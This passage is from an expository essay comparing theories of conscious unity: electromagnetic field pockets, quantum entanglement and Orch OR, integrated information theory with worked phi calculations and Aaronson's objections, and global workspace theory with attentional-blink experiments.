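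No one has yet found such a pocket in a brain. A closed loop of field lines also may not isolate anything. Magnetic field lines nearly always form closed loops, and ordinary fields pass through each other, as the beams of two flashlights do. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy say that some closed structures temporarily block energy in the same range of frequencies, but they would need to show that brain tissue can produce such structures.

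The boundary is also supposed to be useful. *Digital Sentience Requires Solving the Boundary Problem* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2022) gives the example of a model with three poles between two plates. When someone dips it in soapy water, the soap film pulls itself into the shortest connection between the poles. Gómez-Emilsson thinks brains use fields in a similar way, and that a digital simulation could approximate the answer without having the unified state. But each bit of film pulls only on its neighbors, and the film wobbles before it settles, so the example shows how well local interactions can solve a problem that involves a whole system.

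### Wholes that don't divide

Quantum physics does contain wholes that we can't describe part by part. Take two particles that can each be in state 0 or state 1. They might be in the joint state

(00 + 11)/√2

which means that a measurement will find both at 0 or both at 1, with equal probability. Suppose we try to build this from a separate state for each particle, a·0 + b·1 for the first and c·0 + d·1 for the second. Multiplying these gives

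ac·00 + ad·01 + bc·10 + bd·11

Two separate states match the joint state only if ad is zero and ac and bd are not. But if ad is zero, then a or d is zero, which makes ac or bd zero too. So no pair of separate states can match the joint state. Physicists call such particles entangled.

Two coins sealed in boxes can be certain to match because each already shows heads or tails. Wiest points out that a theorem by the physicist John Bell, together with experiments over distances of kilometers, rules out explaining entanglement this way if influences travel only locally. Entanglement therefore meets his requirement for a whole that can't be replaced by local facts.

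The FQxI essay describes three ways to use entanglement. The first identifies an experience with an entangled state. The second identifies it with the collapse of such a state, when many possible outcomes reduce to one. The third uses the vacuum of quantum field theory, which is entangled across all of space even where there are no particles.

Wiest defends a version of the second approach called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, a theory by the physicist Roger Penrose and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff. In this theory, the quantum states are in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells, and each organized collapse is a moment of experience. Wiest says that quantum states evolve as locally as classical ones until collapse, so on his view "at once" means joint action in a single event. But a collapse that happens everywhere simultaneously raises the question of which observer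 it is simultaneous for, as synchronized neurons do.

Entanglement also fits oddly with how definite experiences are. The person at the window sees a definite street and hears definite traffic. If one group of particles definitely represented the street and another definitely represented the traffic, the two groups would not be entangled in the properties that represent them. Wiest answers that a collapse makes some properties definite and leaves particles entangled in others. That is correct, but then the entangled properties would not be the ones that represent the street and the traffic, and we would still need to know why entanglement in other properties unites those contents.

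### Too brief, or too widespread

Most physicists' doubts concern decoherence, in which collisions with surrounding ions and molecules destroy a superposition (a state that combines several possibilities). Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long superpositions could last in the brain. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) describes his figures as conservative.

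| Process | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Superposition of a neuron firing and not firing | 10<sup>−20</sup> |
| Superposition in a microtubule | 10<sup>−13</sup> |
| Brain activity relevant to thought | 10<sup>−3</sup> to 10<sup>−1</sup> |

Even in a microtubule, the superposition would vanish about ten billion times faster than the quickest relevant brain activity.

*Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, a reply from supporters of Orch OR, corrects several of Tegmark's assumptions and calculates that superpositions in microtubules last 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds. Wiest explains that Tegmark assumed an unrealistically large distance between the superposed positions and wrongly treated the living brain as being in thermal equilibrium. The reply also suggests that ordered water and gel around the microtubules might extend the time to between 10<sup>−2</sup> and 10<sup>−1</sup>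 seconds. Without the ordered water and gel, the superposition is still at least ten times too brief for the theory. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, dispute parts of both calculations but conclude that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence.

The philosopher David Pearce accepts that superpositions of neurons are extremely brief and proposes that our experience consists of them anyway. At Tegmark's figure of 10<sup>−20</sup> seconds, a tenth of a second would contain ten billion billion successive states. Light would cross only a small fraction of an atom during each one, so the parts of a state could not influence one another before it ended. Pearce can reply that the parts don't need to, because they already form one state. He would still have to explain how such brief states match a scene that the brain takes many milliseconds to analyze.

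Decoherence also raises the worry that entanglement would unite too much. Collisions destroy a superposition in the brain by entangling the brain with its surroundings, so the entanglement spreads outward. If entanglement unites experiences, it isn't obvious why the air in the room should be left out. The vacuum makes this worse, because its correlations weaken with distance but never reach zero. Wiest suggests that irrelevant entanglements cancel out and that each collapse fixes the boundaries of a subject, but he doesn't offer a calculation that puts the boundary around one person's experience.

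### What would favor a candidate?

Supporters of Orch OR can cite some experiments. Wiest's laboratory gave rats a drug that binds to microtubules, and they took significantly longer to lose consciousness under the anesthetic isoflurane. This suggests that microtubules play a part in anesthesia, but it doesn't show that a quantum state was involved, because microtubules also do many ordinary jobs in cells. Wiest also cites brain scans in which an unusual signal differed between sleep and waking and correlated with performance on memory tasks. The researchers who found the signal took it as a sign of entanglement, but others have challenged this. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* calls quantum theories of the brain largely theoretical and reports Baars and Edelman's objection that microtubules also exist in plant cells and in brain regions that don't contribute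 to consciousness.

*Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes a more direct test. At room temperature, microtubules give off light in a way that suggests their molecules are acting together. If anesthetics disrupt this, the effect should grow with the dose and disappear when the drug is gone. A positive result would strengthen the link between anesthesia and collective states in microtubules. To support the claim that these states bind experience, researchers would also have to show that the extent of such a state in a living brain matched what a person experienced together.

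The FQxI essay suggests making that comparison for every candidate. Researchers would record many people's brain activity and their reports of what they were experiencing, then calculate which pieces of information would be bound together at each moment under each theory. The essay cites an estimate that measuring or simulating a whole human brain at the level of neurons is 20 to 40 years away. It also warns that reports become less reliable when an experiment alters the brain, because a person might keep describing ordinary experience after losing something essential.

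Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's theory makes a more distinctive prediction, which they propose testing by mapping the brain's field, finding the closed pockets and disrupting them with electromagnetic pulses. If a pocket is the boundary of an experience, breaking it should briefly stop the whole experience, not just change what the person sees or hears. But the pulses also make neurons fire, which alone might interrupt consciousness. Researchers would need to compare these pulses with others that disturb the neurons just as much but leave the pocket intact.

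## What does integrated information theory require?

Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) identifies a conscious whole with a set of parts that affect one another so thoroughly that any cut between them would destroy some of what they can do together, rather than with a field or quantum state. Like the simultaneity requirement, it raises doubts about whether computers can be conscious. But it sets no minimum amount of information, treats events up to about a tenth of a second apart as part of one moment, and allows a system to be conscious while nothing in it is changing. It also has two serious problems: it implies that some very simple grids of logic gates are conscious, and nobody can yet calculate its main quantities for a real brain.

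### From experience to matter

Integrated information theory (IIT) starts with experience, whereas most theories of consciousness start with the brain and ask how it could produce experience. IIT's supporters look for properties that every conceivable experience has, which they call axioms, and match each one with a postulate about what the physical substrate must be like. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) present the current version, which has five axioms, in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*.

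| Axiom | Every experience… | The substrate must… |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | exists for itself | have parts that act on one another, not only on outside things |
| Information | is specific | pick out one particular cause and effect by its present state |
| Integration | is a single whole | do this as a whole, not as a collection of separate parts |
| Exclusion | is definite | consist of one definite set of units, at one definite scale |
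| Composition | has a structure | contain smaller groups of units with overlapping causes and effects of their own |

Someone who wakes up and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body can look for each property in that experience. The experience is theirs, and it is this experience rather than another. They see the left and right sides of the room as one scene. The scene includes what is in front of them but not the wall behind their head. Within it, their body lies on the bed and the bed stands in the room.

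In this theory, a thing exists physically if it can both affect things and be affected by them, an ability called cause-effect power. To describe a system's cause-effect power, researchers would put the system into every possible state and record what it did next, producing a table like Tegmark's.

The step from axioms to postulates is a bridging principle, which Albantakis and colleagues call an inference to a good explanation rather than a proof. They then identify an experience with the complete set of causes and effects that a substrate specifies, so every feature of the experience must have a counterpart in that set.

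The theory's list of requirements includes neither simultaneity nor a large amount of information. Albantakis and colleagues consider adding time, because experience usually seems to flow, but they think people can conceive of an experience without flow and even have one, for example in meditation. On the amount of information, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrated information theory* that the theory allows an experience with just one component.

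### Two pairs of units

A simplified version of the theory's measure, close to the early versions, is easy to calculate by hand. An example uses two pairs of units. Each pair has a unit A and a unit B, which are each either 0 or 1 and update at every step. In the first pair, each unit copies the other's last value, while in the second, each unit copies its own. In both pairs, A is now 1 and B is 0.

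| | Units copy each other | Units copy themselves |
|---|---|---|
| State one step ago | A = 0, B = 1 | A = 1, B = 0 |
| Information about the past | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Information left after a cut | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Integrated information | 2 bits | 0 bits |

Each pair could have been in any of four states one step ago. The present state rules out three of them, which gives 2 bits of information about the past. We cut a pair by replacing any signal between A and B with a coin toss. If the units copy each other, their present values after the cut come from coin tosses, so we can't infer anything about the past from them. If each unit copies itself, there were no signals between them to replace, so the cut changes nothing.

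Version 4.0 uses a formula that gives the same answers here:

φ = p log<sub>2</sub>(p/p<sub>cut</sub>)

In this formula, p is the probability that the system goes into the next state it specifies, and p<sub>cut</sub> is that probability after the cut. Both pairs are fully predictable, so p is 1. After the cut, each member of the first pair has a ½ chance of going into the right state, so p<sub>cut</sub> is ¼ and φ is log<sub>2</sub> 4, or 2. For the second pair, p<sub>cut</sub> is still 1, so φ is log<sub>2</sub> 1, or 0. The full method also makes a similar calculation for causes and uses the lower of the two values. It tries every way of dividing the system and uses the one with the lowest φ relative to the maximum possible for such a division.

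The two units that each copy their own state are like two cells of computer memory. They hold 2 bits at once, for as long as we like, but they remain two separate things, so holding information at the same time is not enough to integrate it.

If every unit starts at 0, both pairs will stay at 0 forever, and nobody could tell them apart by watching. Yet the first pair still has 2 bits of integrated information, because if someone changed A to 1, B would become 1 at the next step. Integrated information depends on the power the parts have over each other, even if they aren't using it to process anything. Albantakis and colleagues show the same thing with a network of five units. When one unit is off, it still helps form a single system with the others. When they fix that unit permanently off, the system shrinks to four units and has much less integrated information, although every unit appears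 to be in the same state as before.

### How the theory changed

In 2004, Tononi started from only two features of experience, its unity and the huge number of alternatives to it. His measure, Φ, described what a system could do, regardless of its current state. To calculate it, he divided the system in two, fed every possible output from one half into the other, and measured how varied the responses were. He then repeated this in the other direction and added the results. For the units that copy each other, this method gives 1 bit in each direction, so the total is again 2 bits.

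Adding the two directions let a system score well with influence running only one way. Tononi gave the example of a chain of four units, each affecting only the next. It had a Φ of 10 bits, although the last unit affected nothing. In version 4.0 the same chain scores zero, because every part of a conscious system must both affect the rest and be affected by it.

Version 2.0 made the measure depend on the system's current state but counted only causes. Version 3.0, from 2014, counted effects too and was the first to state the axioms explicitly. It also ruled out overlap between conscious systems. In 2004, the theory allowed one neuron to belong to several at once, but Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, allow it to belong to only one.

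In version 4.0, system integrated information (φ<sub>s</sub>) determines which set of units is conscious, and Φ measures how much consciousness that set has. To find Φ, researchers look at every group of units in the set, from single units upward. A group contributes a "distinction" if it has a cause and an effect that cutting up the group would destroy. Distinctions whose causes or effects overlap are joined by "relations". Φ is the total integrated information of all the distinctions and relations. A set of n units can have up to 2<sup>(2<sup>n</sup> − 1)</sup> − 1 relations, so the maximum grows from 127 for three units to about 2.1 billion for five.

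### Which units, and for how long?

Many overlapping sets of neurons in a brain have some integrated information, but the theory counts only the set with the most as conscious. In a three-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, units A and B together have a φ<sub>s</sub> of 0.17, all three units have 0.13, and A alone has 0.06. The theory therefore implies that the pair is conscious, and that neither the trio nor A has an experience of its own. Supporters use the term "complex" for a set that has more integrated information than any set it overlaps, and "main complex" for the complex with the highest φ<sub>s</sub> in a brain.

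This rule leads to a prediction about split brains. Tononi and Koch imagine gradually weakening the 200 million fibers between the hemispheres. At some point, a tiny further change would make the whole brain's integrated information drop below that of the hemispheres, and one mind would suddenly become two. Since complexes can't overlap, the theory rules out the partial unity that Hurley described, in which two experiences share a headache.

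The theory defines the length of a moment in the same way. In his 2004 paper, Tononi imagines stimulating one half of a brain in many different ways and looking for effects in the other half. After a tenth of a millisecond, no signal would have had time to cross, so there would be no effects and Φ would be zero. After about 100 milliseconds, different stimuli would have different effects. After much longer, the brain would settle into states that depended less and less on the stimulation. Tononi therefore expects Φ to be highest between tens and hundreds of milliseconds. In version 4.0, the correct unit size and step length are those that give the highest φ<sub>s</sub> out of all possible sizes and lengths. Tononi and Koch conclude that we have experiences lasting about 100 milliseconds, and no others lasting a microsecond or an hour.

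In integrated information theory, "at once" means within one time step, and a step can be long. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that a neuron's state might simply be whether it fired during a 100-millisecond step. If one neuron fires at the start of that step and another fires 60 milliseconds later, both are in the "fired" state for the same moment. A being whose parts affected one another more slowly could have much longer moments.

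The theory also distinguishes how long a moment lasts from how much time a person seems to experience in it. *Why does time feel the way it does* (2024) tries to explain the feeling that time flows by the causes and effects in a grid of units whose connections run in one direction. On this account, all the structure behind a sense of past and future exists within a single moment. This resembles the retentional model, in which a brief state presents a whole tune.

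### Why a computer falls short

Supporters of IIT say that today's computers would experience nothing, or next to nothing, even if they simulated a human brain perfectly. Campero and colleagues note that the reason is not obvious, and that Chalmers once publicly asked for an explanation.

Integrated information theory is concerned with how a machine's physical parts affect one another, not with what the machine does. Albantakis and colleagues compare three small circuits that could each run a tollbooth by counting eight coins before opening the gate. Each circuit has three units and cycles through eight states. The circuits give the same outputs for the same inputs, but their units are connected differently. The first circuit has a Φ of 21.01 and the second has 3.64. The third isn't a single system, because one unit affects the other two but neither affects it.

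Findlay and colleagues applied this reasoning to a simple model of a standard computer by having it simulate a small integrated system and comparing the two. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), the computer's causes and effects were fundamentally different from those of the system it simulated. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that a physical computer would probably break up into many small parts, whatever software it ran.

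The theory assigns a system little or no integrated information if it can be divided where the connections are weak or run only one way. Computers have many such places, because engineers build them from modules that exchange data through a few shared routes, and most memory cells have no direct effect on most others. Simulating neurons doesn't solve this problem, because each unit of a complex must itself be well integrated. Albantakis and colleagues think this is likely for a real neuron but not for a virtual one, whose parts may be scattered across the machine.

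This verdict depends little on whether a computer works one step at a time. A computer with millions of processors running in parallel would fail too if it divided into separate modules. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that material doesn't matter under the theory, so a silicon chip with the same internal pattern of causes and effects as a brain would have the same consciousness. The theory could therefore be consistent both with Chalmers's claim that replacing neurons with suitable chips preserves experience and with the claim that no experience is left when one worker updates all the records.

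Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, say we can already use the postulates to prove that present-day computers would not share our experience. "Prove" is too strong, because Findlay and colleagues analyzed a toy model, and nobody has calculated the integrated information of a real computer at every scale. But if the theory is right, the modular design of computers is a good reason to expect a low value.

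### A conscious grid

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a very simple machine can have a great deal of integration. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, he describes a machine that takes a list of n numbers, treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial, and calculates the polynomial's value at n points. DVD players use this kind of mathematics to correct errors. Every large group of outputs depends heavily on every large group of inputs, so the machine is extremely hard to divide into independent parts.

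Under an early version of the measure, Aaronson found that every way of cutting this machine in two tied for the lowest relative score, which left Φ undefined. He fixed this by making the machine calculate half as many values and output each one twice. That reduced the amount of integration but gave Φ a definite value of (n/2) log<sub>2</sub> p, where p is the number of values each variable can take. With 10<sup>14</sup> variables, Φ would be higher than any plausible figure for a human brain. The machine doesn't need many connections, because similar results are possible with an expander graph, a network in which each gate connects to only a few others but any group of gates reaches many outside it.

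Tononi accepted the conclusion and replied that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious. (An XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.) He asked Aaronson to consider what it is like to look at a blank wall. Even in this seemingly empty experience, the viewer is aware of a huge number of places, each to the left or right of others, above or below them, and nearer or farther away. Tononi thinks that something physical must specify all these relations and that a grid has the right causes and effects to do it.

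Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, answers that a rope also has places along it, in a definite order. But gates arranged in a line have a tiny Φ however many there are, while a square grid of a million gates has a Φ of around 1,000. If the experience of seeing a wall is evidence that a grid is conscious, the experience of seeing a rope should be evidence that a line is conscious. Tononi could reply that a line specifies the right relations but isn't integrated enough to be a subject. That reply would make the argument from the wall less independent of the theory, because we would need the theory to determine which structures the argument applies to.

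Tononi also argues that scientists should test theories against facts, not common sense. He cites the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons but contributes little to consciousness. IIT predicts this because the cerebellum is made up of separate modules. Aaronson asks how anyone knows that the cerebellum doesn't have a consciousness of its own. He says that if we can't rely on common sense to rule out a conscious grid, we can't rely on it to rule out a conscious cerebellum either. He compares the theory to a thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice. People would replace the thermometer, because boiling water is part of what they mean by "hot".

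Barrett and colleagues defend a milder interpretation. On this view, an inactive grid has at most an unchanging experience of empty space, with no objects, thoughts or sense of time. They suggest measuring average Φ, how much an experience varies and how complex its structure is. The grid would score highly only on average Φ. This makes the conclusion less shocking, but it requires giving up the idea that Φ alone measures how much consciousness a system has.

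Aaronson's objection is strong evidence against the claim that a large Φ is enough for consciousness. It isn't evidence against the claim that consciousness needs integration, or against the simultaneity requirement, because both are only claims about what is necessary. Aaronson himself allows that a large Φ might be one necessary condition among others.

### The unfolded twin

Another objection concerns evidence. Suppose a network of three units connected in a loop updates ten times before it answers a question. Engineers could get the same answers by building ten copies of the three units and arranging them in layers, with each layer passing its results to the next. A network like this, in which signals travel only forward, is called feed-forward, and its φ<sub>s</sub> is always zero. According to IIT, the looped network is conscious to some degree, but the feed-forward one isn't conscious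 at all.

Adrien Doerig and colleagues based their unfolding argument on such pairs. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2026) explains that researchers learn what people are experiencing from what they say and do, and the twins say and do the same things. An experiment that swapped one twin for the other would get the same reports, but the theory's prediction would change completely. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) argues that researchers can't test the theory's predictions directly because the process that supposedly produces consciousness need not accompany any particular behavior.

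Albantakis and colleagues accept that feed-forward twins are possible and conclude that behavior is a poor guide to consciousness. They would test the theory on human brains before extending it to other systems. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) cites several published replies to the unfolding argument, and a counter-reply which argues that theories like IIT can't be defended by appeal to first-person experience.

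Starting with humans is reasonable up to a point. If people lose consciousness whenever their brains become less integrated, that supports a link between integration and consciousness in brains. But it wouldn't show that an unfolded twin had no experience, because a theory based on what brains do could explain the same results. The simultaneity requirement has the same problem, because a brain emulation that does one calculation at a time would give the same reports as the brain it emulates.

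Hoel extends the argument to functionalist theories, since researchers could also swap one program for a different one with the same outputs. Theories based only on outputs avoid this problem, but he considers them trivial because nothing could contradict them. He thinks a theory based on learning could avoid the problem, because a fixed feed-forward network can't indefinitely replace a network that keeps changing its own connections, as brains do. But he says this doesn't show whether the loops or the learning matter for consciousness.

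### Can anyone calculate Φ?

Barrett and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the theory's ambitions, conclude that Φ isn't well defined for real physical systems. Researchers have calculated it only for toy systems of on-off units that update in steps.

To calculate Φ, we need to know how likely each next state is, given only the present state. Many descriptions of a brain don't provide this. Suppose we record only whether each neuron is firing during the present 10 milliseconds. Whether it fires next also depends on how recently it fired before, which our description leaves out, so the present state doesn't determine a single set of probabilities for the next one. In the underlying physics, the next state might depend only on the present one, but IIT compares descriptions at every scale, so it also needs a way to calculate Φ for descriptions where earlier states matter.

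IIT also has difficulty with continuous quantities. Its calculations start by treating all of a system's possible states as equally likely. That works for a unit with two states, but probability can't be spread evenly over a voltage that has no exact upper or lower limit. Barrett and colleagues also point out that the most successful theories in fundamental physics describe continuous fields. They suggest rewriting IIT in terms of fields, perhaps with the brain's electromagnetic field as the conscious thing and neurons as the structure supporting it.

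Barrett and colleagues mention one possible revision that would bring integrated information theory much closer to the simultaneity requirement. A new version might use only the geometry of a system's state at one instant and leave out past and future states. Causes would still matter, since they produce the complicated states, but the measure would no longer include them. No such version exists yet, and Barrett and colleagues are agnostic about whether a successful revision is possible.

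If Φ has no definite value for a brain, no one can say exactly how much more integrated a brain is than a computer. The contrast between the two pairs of units is still clear, and so is the general claim that some systems are more integrated than others. But experiments on people have to use rough stand-ins for Φ, which may behave differently from one another.

### Do the axioms hold for every experience?

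Tononi and Boly consider the axioms irrefutable. They ask readers to try to imagine an experience that lacks one of the properties. If someone tries to imagine a flash and a bang as independent parts of one experience, they say, the result is a "flashbang", which is a whole. If the person imagines them in two different minds, there are two experiences, each whole.

This reply doesn't depend on surveying human experiences, so it avoids the problem of a narrow sample. But like the similar argument that Percy and Gómez-Emilsson discuss, it guarantees unity only by the way it counts experiences.

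Exclusion is harder to defend. Barrett and colleagues call it a reasonable assumption but say it isn't obvious from introspection. If a smaller part of your brain had a separate experience of only the left side of a room while you saw the whole room, you wouldn't notice, because that experience wouldn't be yours. Tononi and Boly can correctly say that your own experience contains exactly what it contains, but that doesn't rule out a smaller experience alongside it. The theory has to rule this out to stop complexes from overlapping.

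The information axiom has a similar gap. Every experience is the particular experience it is, but the same is true of any object. The axiom is too trivial to deny, and nothing in it suggests a formula with logarithms. In 2018, Bayne argued that the axioms generally face this difficulty, because some aren't self-evident and others are too thin to constrain a theory much. Aaronson asks why the measure has changed so often if the axioms determine it. Albantakis and colleagues reply that version 4.0 has the only measure of information that fits the postulates. Even if they are right, someone could accept the axioms and reject the postulates.

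Björn Merker and colleagues challenge the theory's final step. They argue that Φ measures how efficiently information spreads through a varied network, and that this efficiency is useful to a brain but isn't consciousness. Electrical power grids can have it too. Supporters can accept that such grids are conscious, as they can with Aaronson's machine, but introspection gives no reason to believe it.

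### A complex that moves

The theory describes a single moment, but a brain changes from one moment to the next. Tononi and Koch say that which neurons belong to the main complex may also change to some extent. Barrett and colleagues expect the boundaries of complexes to shift constantly.

Percy and Gómez-Emilsson ask what happens to a person when the main complex moves. Suppose it is a set of neurons toward the back of the brain at one moment and an entirely different set farther forward at the next. The theory might imply that the same subject has jumped between the two places without crossing the space between them, which would be strange for a physical object. Or it might require a subject to occupy a continuous path through space and time, in which case one subject has ended and another has begun. The person would notice nothing, because the new complex could draw on the same memories.

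Percy and Gómez-Emilsson call this an apparent dilemma and suggest ways the theory might escape it. For example, the main complex might hardly move in practice if the same well-connected region always had the highest φ<sub>s</sub>. Supporters could also accept a series of brief subjects, since none of the axioms requires a subject to last. It would be more awkward if a complex moved while someone was reading two words. One complex might then contain the first word and a different complex the second, and the reader would never experience the words together. To explain how a reader does experience them together, the theory needs both words to be in a single complex at a single step.

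### How close is this to the simultaneity requirement?

The two come closest to agreeing on this last point. For Tononi and Boly, an experience is a structure that exists "here and now", not a process that unfolds. Everything in one experience must therefore belong to one state of one system. Stern, who thought we could experience a tune as a whole even though its notes are not simultaneous, would disagree with both.

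But a state in IIT can cover a tenth of a second of activity. In Bennett's terms, the theory requires all the neurons' coarse states to hold at the same time during one step, while the spikes behind those states only have to occur at some point within it. So IIT doesn't support a requirement of exact co-instantiation. It also doesn't support Gómez-Emilsson's comparison of interacting parts to meshed gears, because under IIT, interacting parts are one thing if no cut leaves their causal powers intact.

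The theory is less clear about small amounts of information. Two units that copy each other could form a complex with a tiny Φ, and on a strict reading they would have a tiny experience. Tononi and Boly call such things "ontological dust" and say they wouldn't be conscious in any meaningful way, which seems to imply a threshold, though they don't give a figure. They also think that even an experience of darkness and silence has an immensely rich structure. If so, every experience like ours needs a great deal of integrated information. This conclusion rests on their analysis of what experiences contain, and people who find their own experience sparse may not accept it.

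IIT conflicts most sharply with this claim over whether consciousness requires processing. If consciousness requires a system to process a lot of information at once, a huge grid of working gates that are switched on but never change has no experience. According to IIT, the grid could have a vast experience of empty space. IIT also implies that a supercomputer that processes an enormous amount at once, combining millions of numbers in every clock cycle, has almost no experience if its modules have little effect on one another.

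## What does global workspace theory require?

Global workspace theory, unlike integrated information theory, ties consciousness to activity. On this theory, information becomes conscious when the brain selects it and makes it available to many specialized processes, including those for memory, speech and planning. The brain processes a great deal of information at once, but only a little of it is conscious at any time. The theory sets no fixed time for that information to reach the many processes, so a slow or serial machine might qualify. Critics doubt that the theory explains experience rather than just what people can report and act on.

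### From a noisy room to a single name

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory in 1988. *From cacophony to hierarchy* compares the workspace to a small lit stage watched by an audience of specialized processes. Suppose you are at a party, listening to a friend, when someone across the room says your name. On Baars's theory, you come to hear it in four steps:

1. Separate processes work on your friend's words, the other voices, the faces around you and your balance, all at the same time and unconsciously. One of them recognizes your name.
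2. The results compete for a workspace that has room for very little. Strong signals have an advantage, and so do those that matter to you.
3. Your name wins. Feedback strengthens the activity that represents it and suppresses its rivals, so you lose track of what your friend is saying.
4. The other processes receive the name. You can now turn your head, remember the moment later or wonder what the person is saying about you.

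According to *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?*, the specialized processes normally exchange information only along fixed routes, which lets the brain handle a lot of input in parallel. But a person has to do things in some order, so the brain needs the competition to select the most important information, which the processes can then share.

Baars's theory is mainly psychological. In 1998 the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux, with a colleague, proposed a neuronal version in which cells with long-range connections link the specialized processes. These cells are especially common in the frontal and parietal parts of the brain. Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, describe how a signal enters this network through "ignition". A weak signal fades as it travels.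 If a signal is strong enough when it reaches the higher areas, they send feedback that amplifies it, and the whole network quickly settles into a self-sustaining pattern.

Dehaene's *La temporalité du traitement conscient* (2026) gives a typical timetable for conscious processing. Signals sweep forward through the brain during the first 100 milliseconds after a stimulus, and local feedback loops form during the next 100. Feedback from higher areas amplifies the signal at 200–300 milliseconds, and activity is sustained from about 300 to 600. A spoken name would take longer, since the brain can't recognize it until enough of the name has been spoken.

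Mashour and colleagues describe an experiment in which monkeys looked for faint visual stimuli. The stimuli caused activity in early visual areas whether or not the monkeys reported them, but only the reported ones produced strong, lasting activity in the frontal cortex. The frontal activity also appeared when monkeys reported a stimulus that wasn't there, so it matched what they reported better than what was on the screen.

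### How little fits in the workspace

According to Dehaene (2026), in *Bref historique des recherches sur la conscience*, the theory predicts that people can consciously process only one mental object at a time. *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* allows a small number of items. These claims may be compatible, because one object can have many parts. Mashour and colleagues suggest that attention increases activity for all of an object's features, wherever the brain represents them, so that its color, shape and position enter consciousness together.

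Likewise, when a reader experiences two words together, the workspace could hold them as a pair. The theory can explain Percy and Gómez-Emilsson's example only if a single content can include both words.

Global workspace theory doesn't seem to set a minimum amount of information. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* describes a network that meets the theory's functional criteria with two outlying neurons joined to a small workspace with feedback. Many people would doubt that such a network is conscious. A supporter of the theory could require more processes or a richer workspace, but would then have to explain how much is enough.

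Even a simple conscious content can involve a lot of neural activity. The human workspace has millions of neurons, and what a person experiences depends on which of them are active and which are inhibited. If we count alternatives as Tononi does, hearing your name could carry a great deal of information, because the same neurons could have settled into a huge number of other patterns. But global workspace theory doesn't say that consciousness requires a large number of alternatives.

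Global workspace theory requires information to be broadcast widely, which is a different kind of integration from the one integrated information theory requires. A radio station can send one program to a million radios without turning them into a single radio. The comparison isn't exact, because receivers in the brain also send signals back, but they can still do most of their work separately. *AI and Consciousness* points out that the two theories could therefore conflict over whether a computer with a workspace is conscious, because a modular machine can broadcast information without being highly integrated.

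### Two targets in half a second

Psychologists test how much people can take in consciously by asking them to notice two things in quick succession. In a typical experiment described in *Attention-Setting and Human Mental Function*, people watch a stream of digits, each shown for a tenth of a second, and try to remember the two letters hidden among them. They usually report the first letter more than 85% of the time, but may miss the second up to 60% more than the first. This lapse, called the attentional blink, is worst when the second letter comes 200–300 milliseconds after the first, and people recover by about 500 milliseconds.

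Slow eyesight doesn't explain the attentional blink. *Visual attention* reports that people asked to find just one letter do almost perfectly, even if each item appears for only 10 milliseconds with a 90-millisecond gap before the next. A second target that comes immediately after the first often escapes the blink, apparently because the two enter memory together. So the bottleneck may admit more than one thing at a time if they arrive close together.

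In a version that Dehaene describes, the second target was a word, and people rated how visible it was. Most ratings were near either end of the scale, as we would expect if ignition either happens or doesn't. For roughly the first 180 milliseconds, the brain responded the same way to words people saw and words they missed. The responses diverged at around 270 milliseconds.

A second effect, the psychological refractory period, is a delay in responding to the second of two stimuli. Marti, Sigman and Dehaene (2011), in *A shared cortical bottleneck underlying Attentional Blink and Psychological Refractory Period*, produced both effects with one task. People heard a high or low tone and pressed a button to say which it was. They then did the same for a Y or a Z, which appeared in a stream of other letters 100, 200, 400 or 900 milliseconds after the tone.

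When the gap shrank from 200 to 100 milliseconds, people took about 103 milliseconds longer to respond to the letter, measured from when it appeared. Showing the letter 100 milliseconds earlier therefore didn't make them respond any sooner, as if they had to deal with the tone first. Between gaps of 400 and 900 milliseconds, shortening the gap by 100 milliseconds added only about 13 milliseconds to their response time. At the three shorter gaps, people also missed the letter more often when they were slow to respond to the tone.

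Marti and colleagues recorded the magnetic fields of people's brains during the task. Responses to the letter at about 270 and 350 milliseconds were not delayed, even while people were busy with the tone. Later responses, which normally came at about 430 and 550 milliseconds, were delayed when people saw the letter and greatly reduced when they missed it. The blink is common but affects some people less than others, and Marti and colleagues left out six people who rarely missed the letter, so the brain analysis covered only ten.

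People don't seem to notice the delay. Dehaene reports that their estimates of how long the second task took stay about the same however long the delay was. They also tend to judge that the letter appeared when they finished with the tone, or later. If they had been conscious of the letter all along, we might expect them to remember seeing it before they finished with the tone.

But these experiments may show a limit on something other than experience. *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) concludes that the refractory period comes from a bottleneck in choosing actions and probably in retrieving memories. Someone could experience the letter immediately but have to wait to decide which button to press. The blink is harder to explain that way, since people usually answer at the end, without time pressure. Still, *Distinct neural bases of subcomponents of the attentional blink*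 lists several possible causes, including slow shifts of attention, a temporary limit on working memory and the suppression of distracting items. If working memory is the cause, people might briefly experience the second letter and lose it before they can report it.

### Why the street seems full

If the workspace holds so little, why does the person at the window seem to experience a whole street? Supporters answer that most of the street is available to the workspace but not experienced. When the person wonders about the color of a parked car, attention brings the color into the workspace within a fraction of a second. Because the color is there every time they check, they wrongly conclude that they were seeing it all along, just as someone might think a refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever they open the door.

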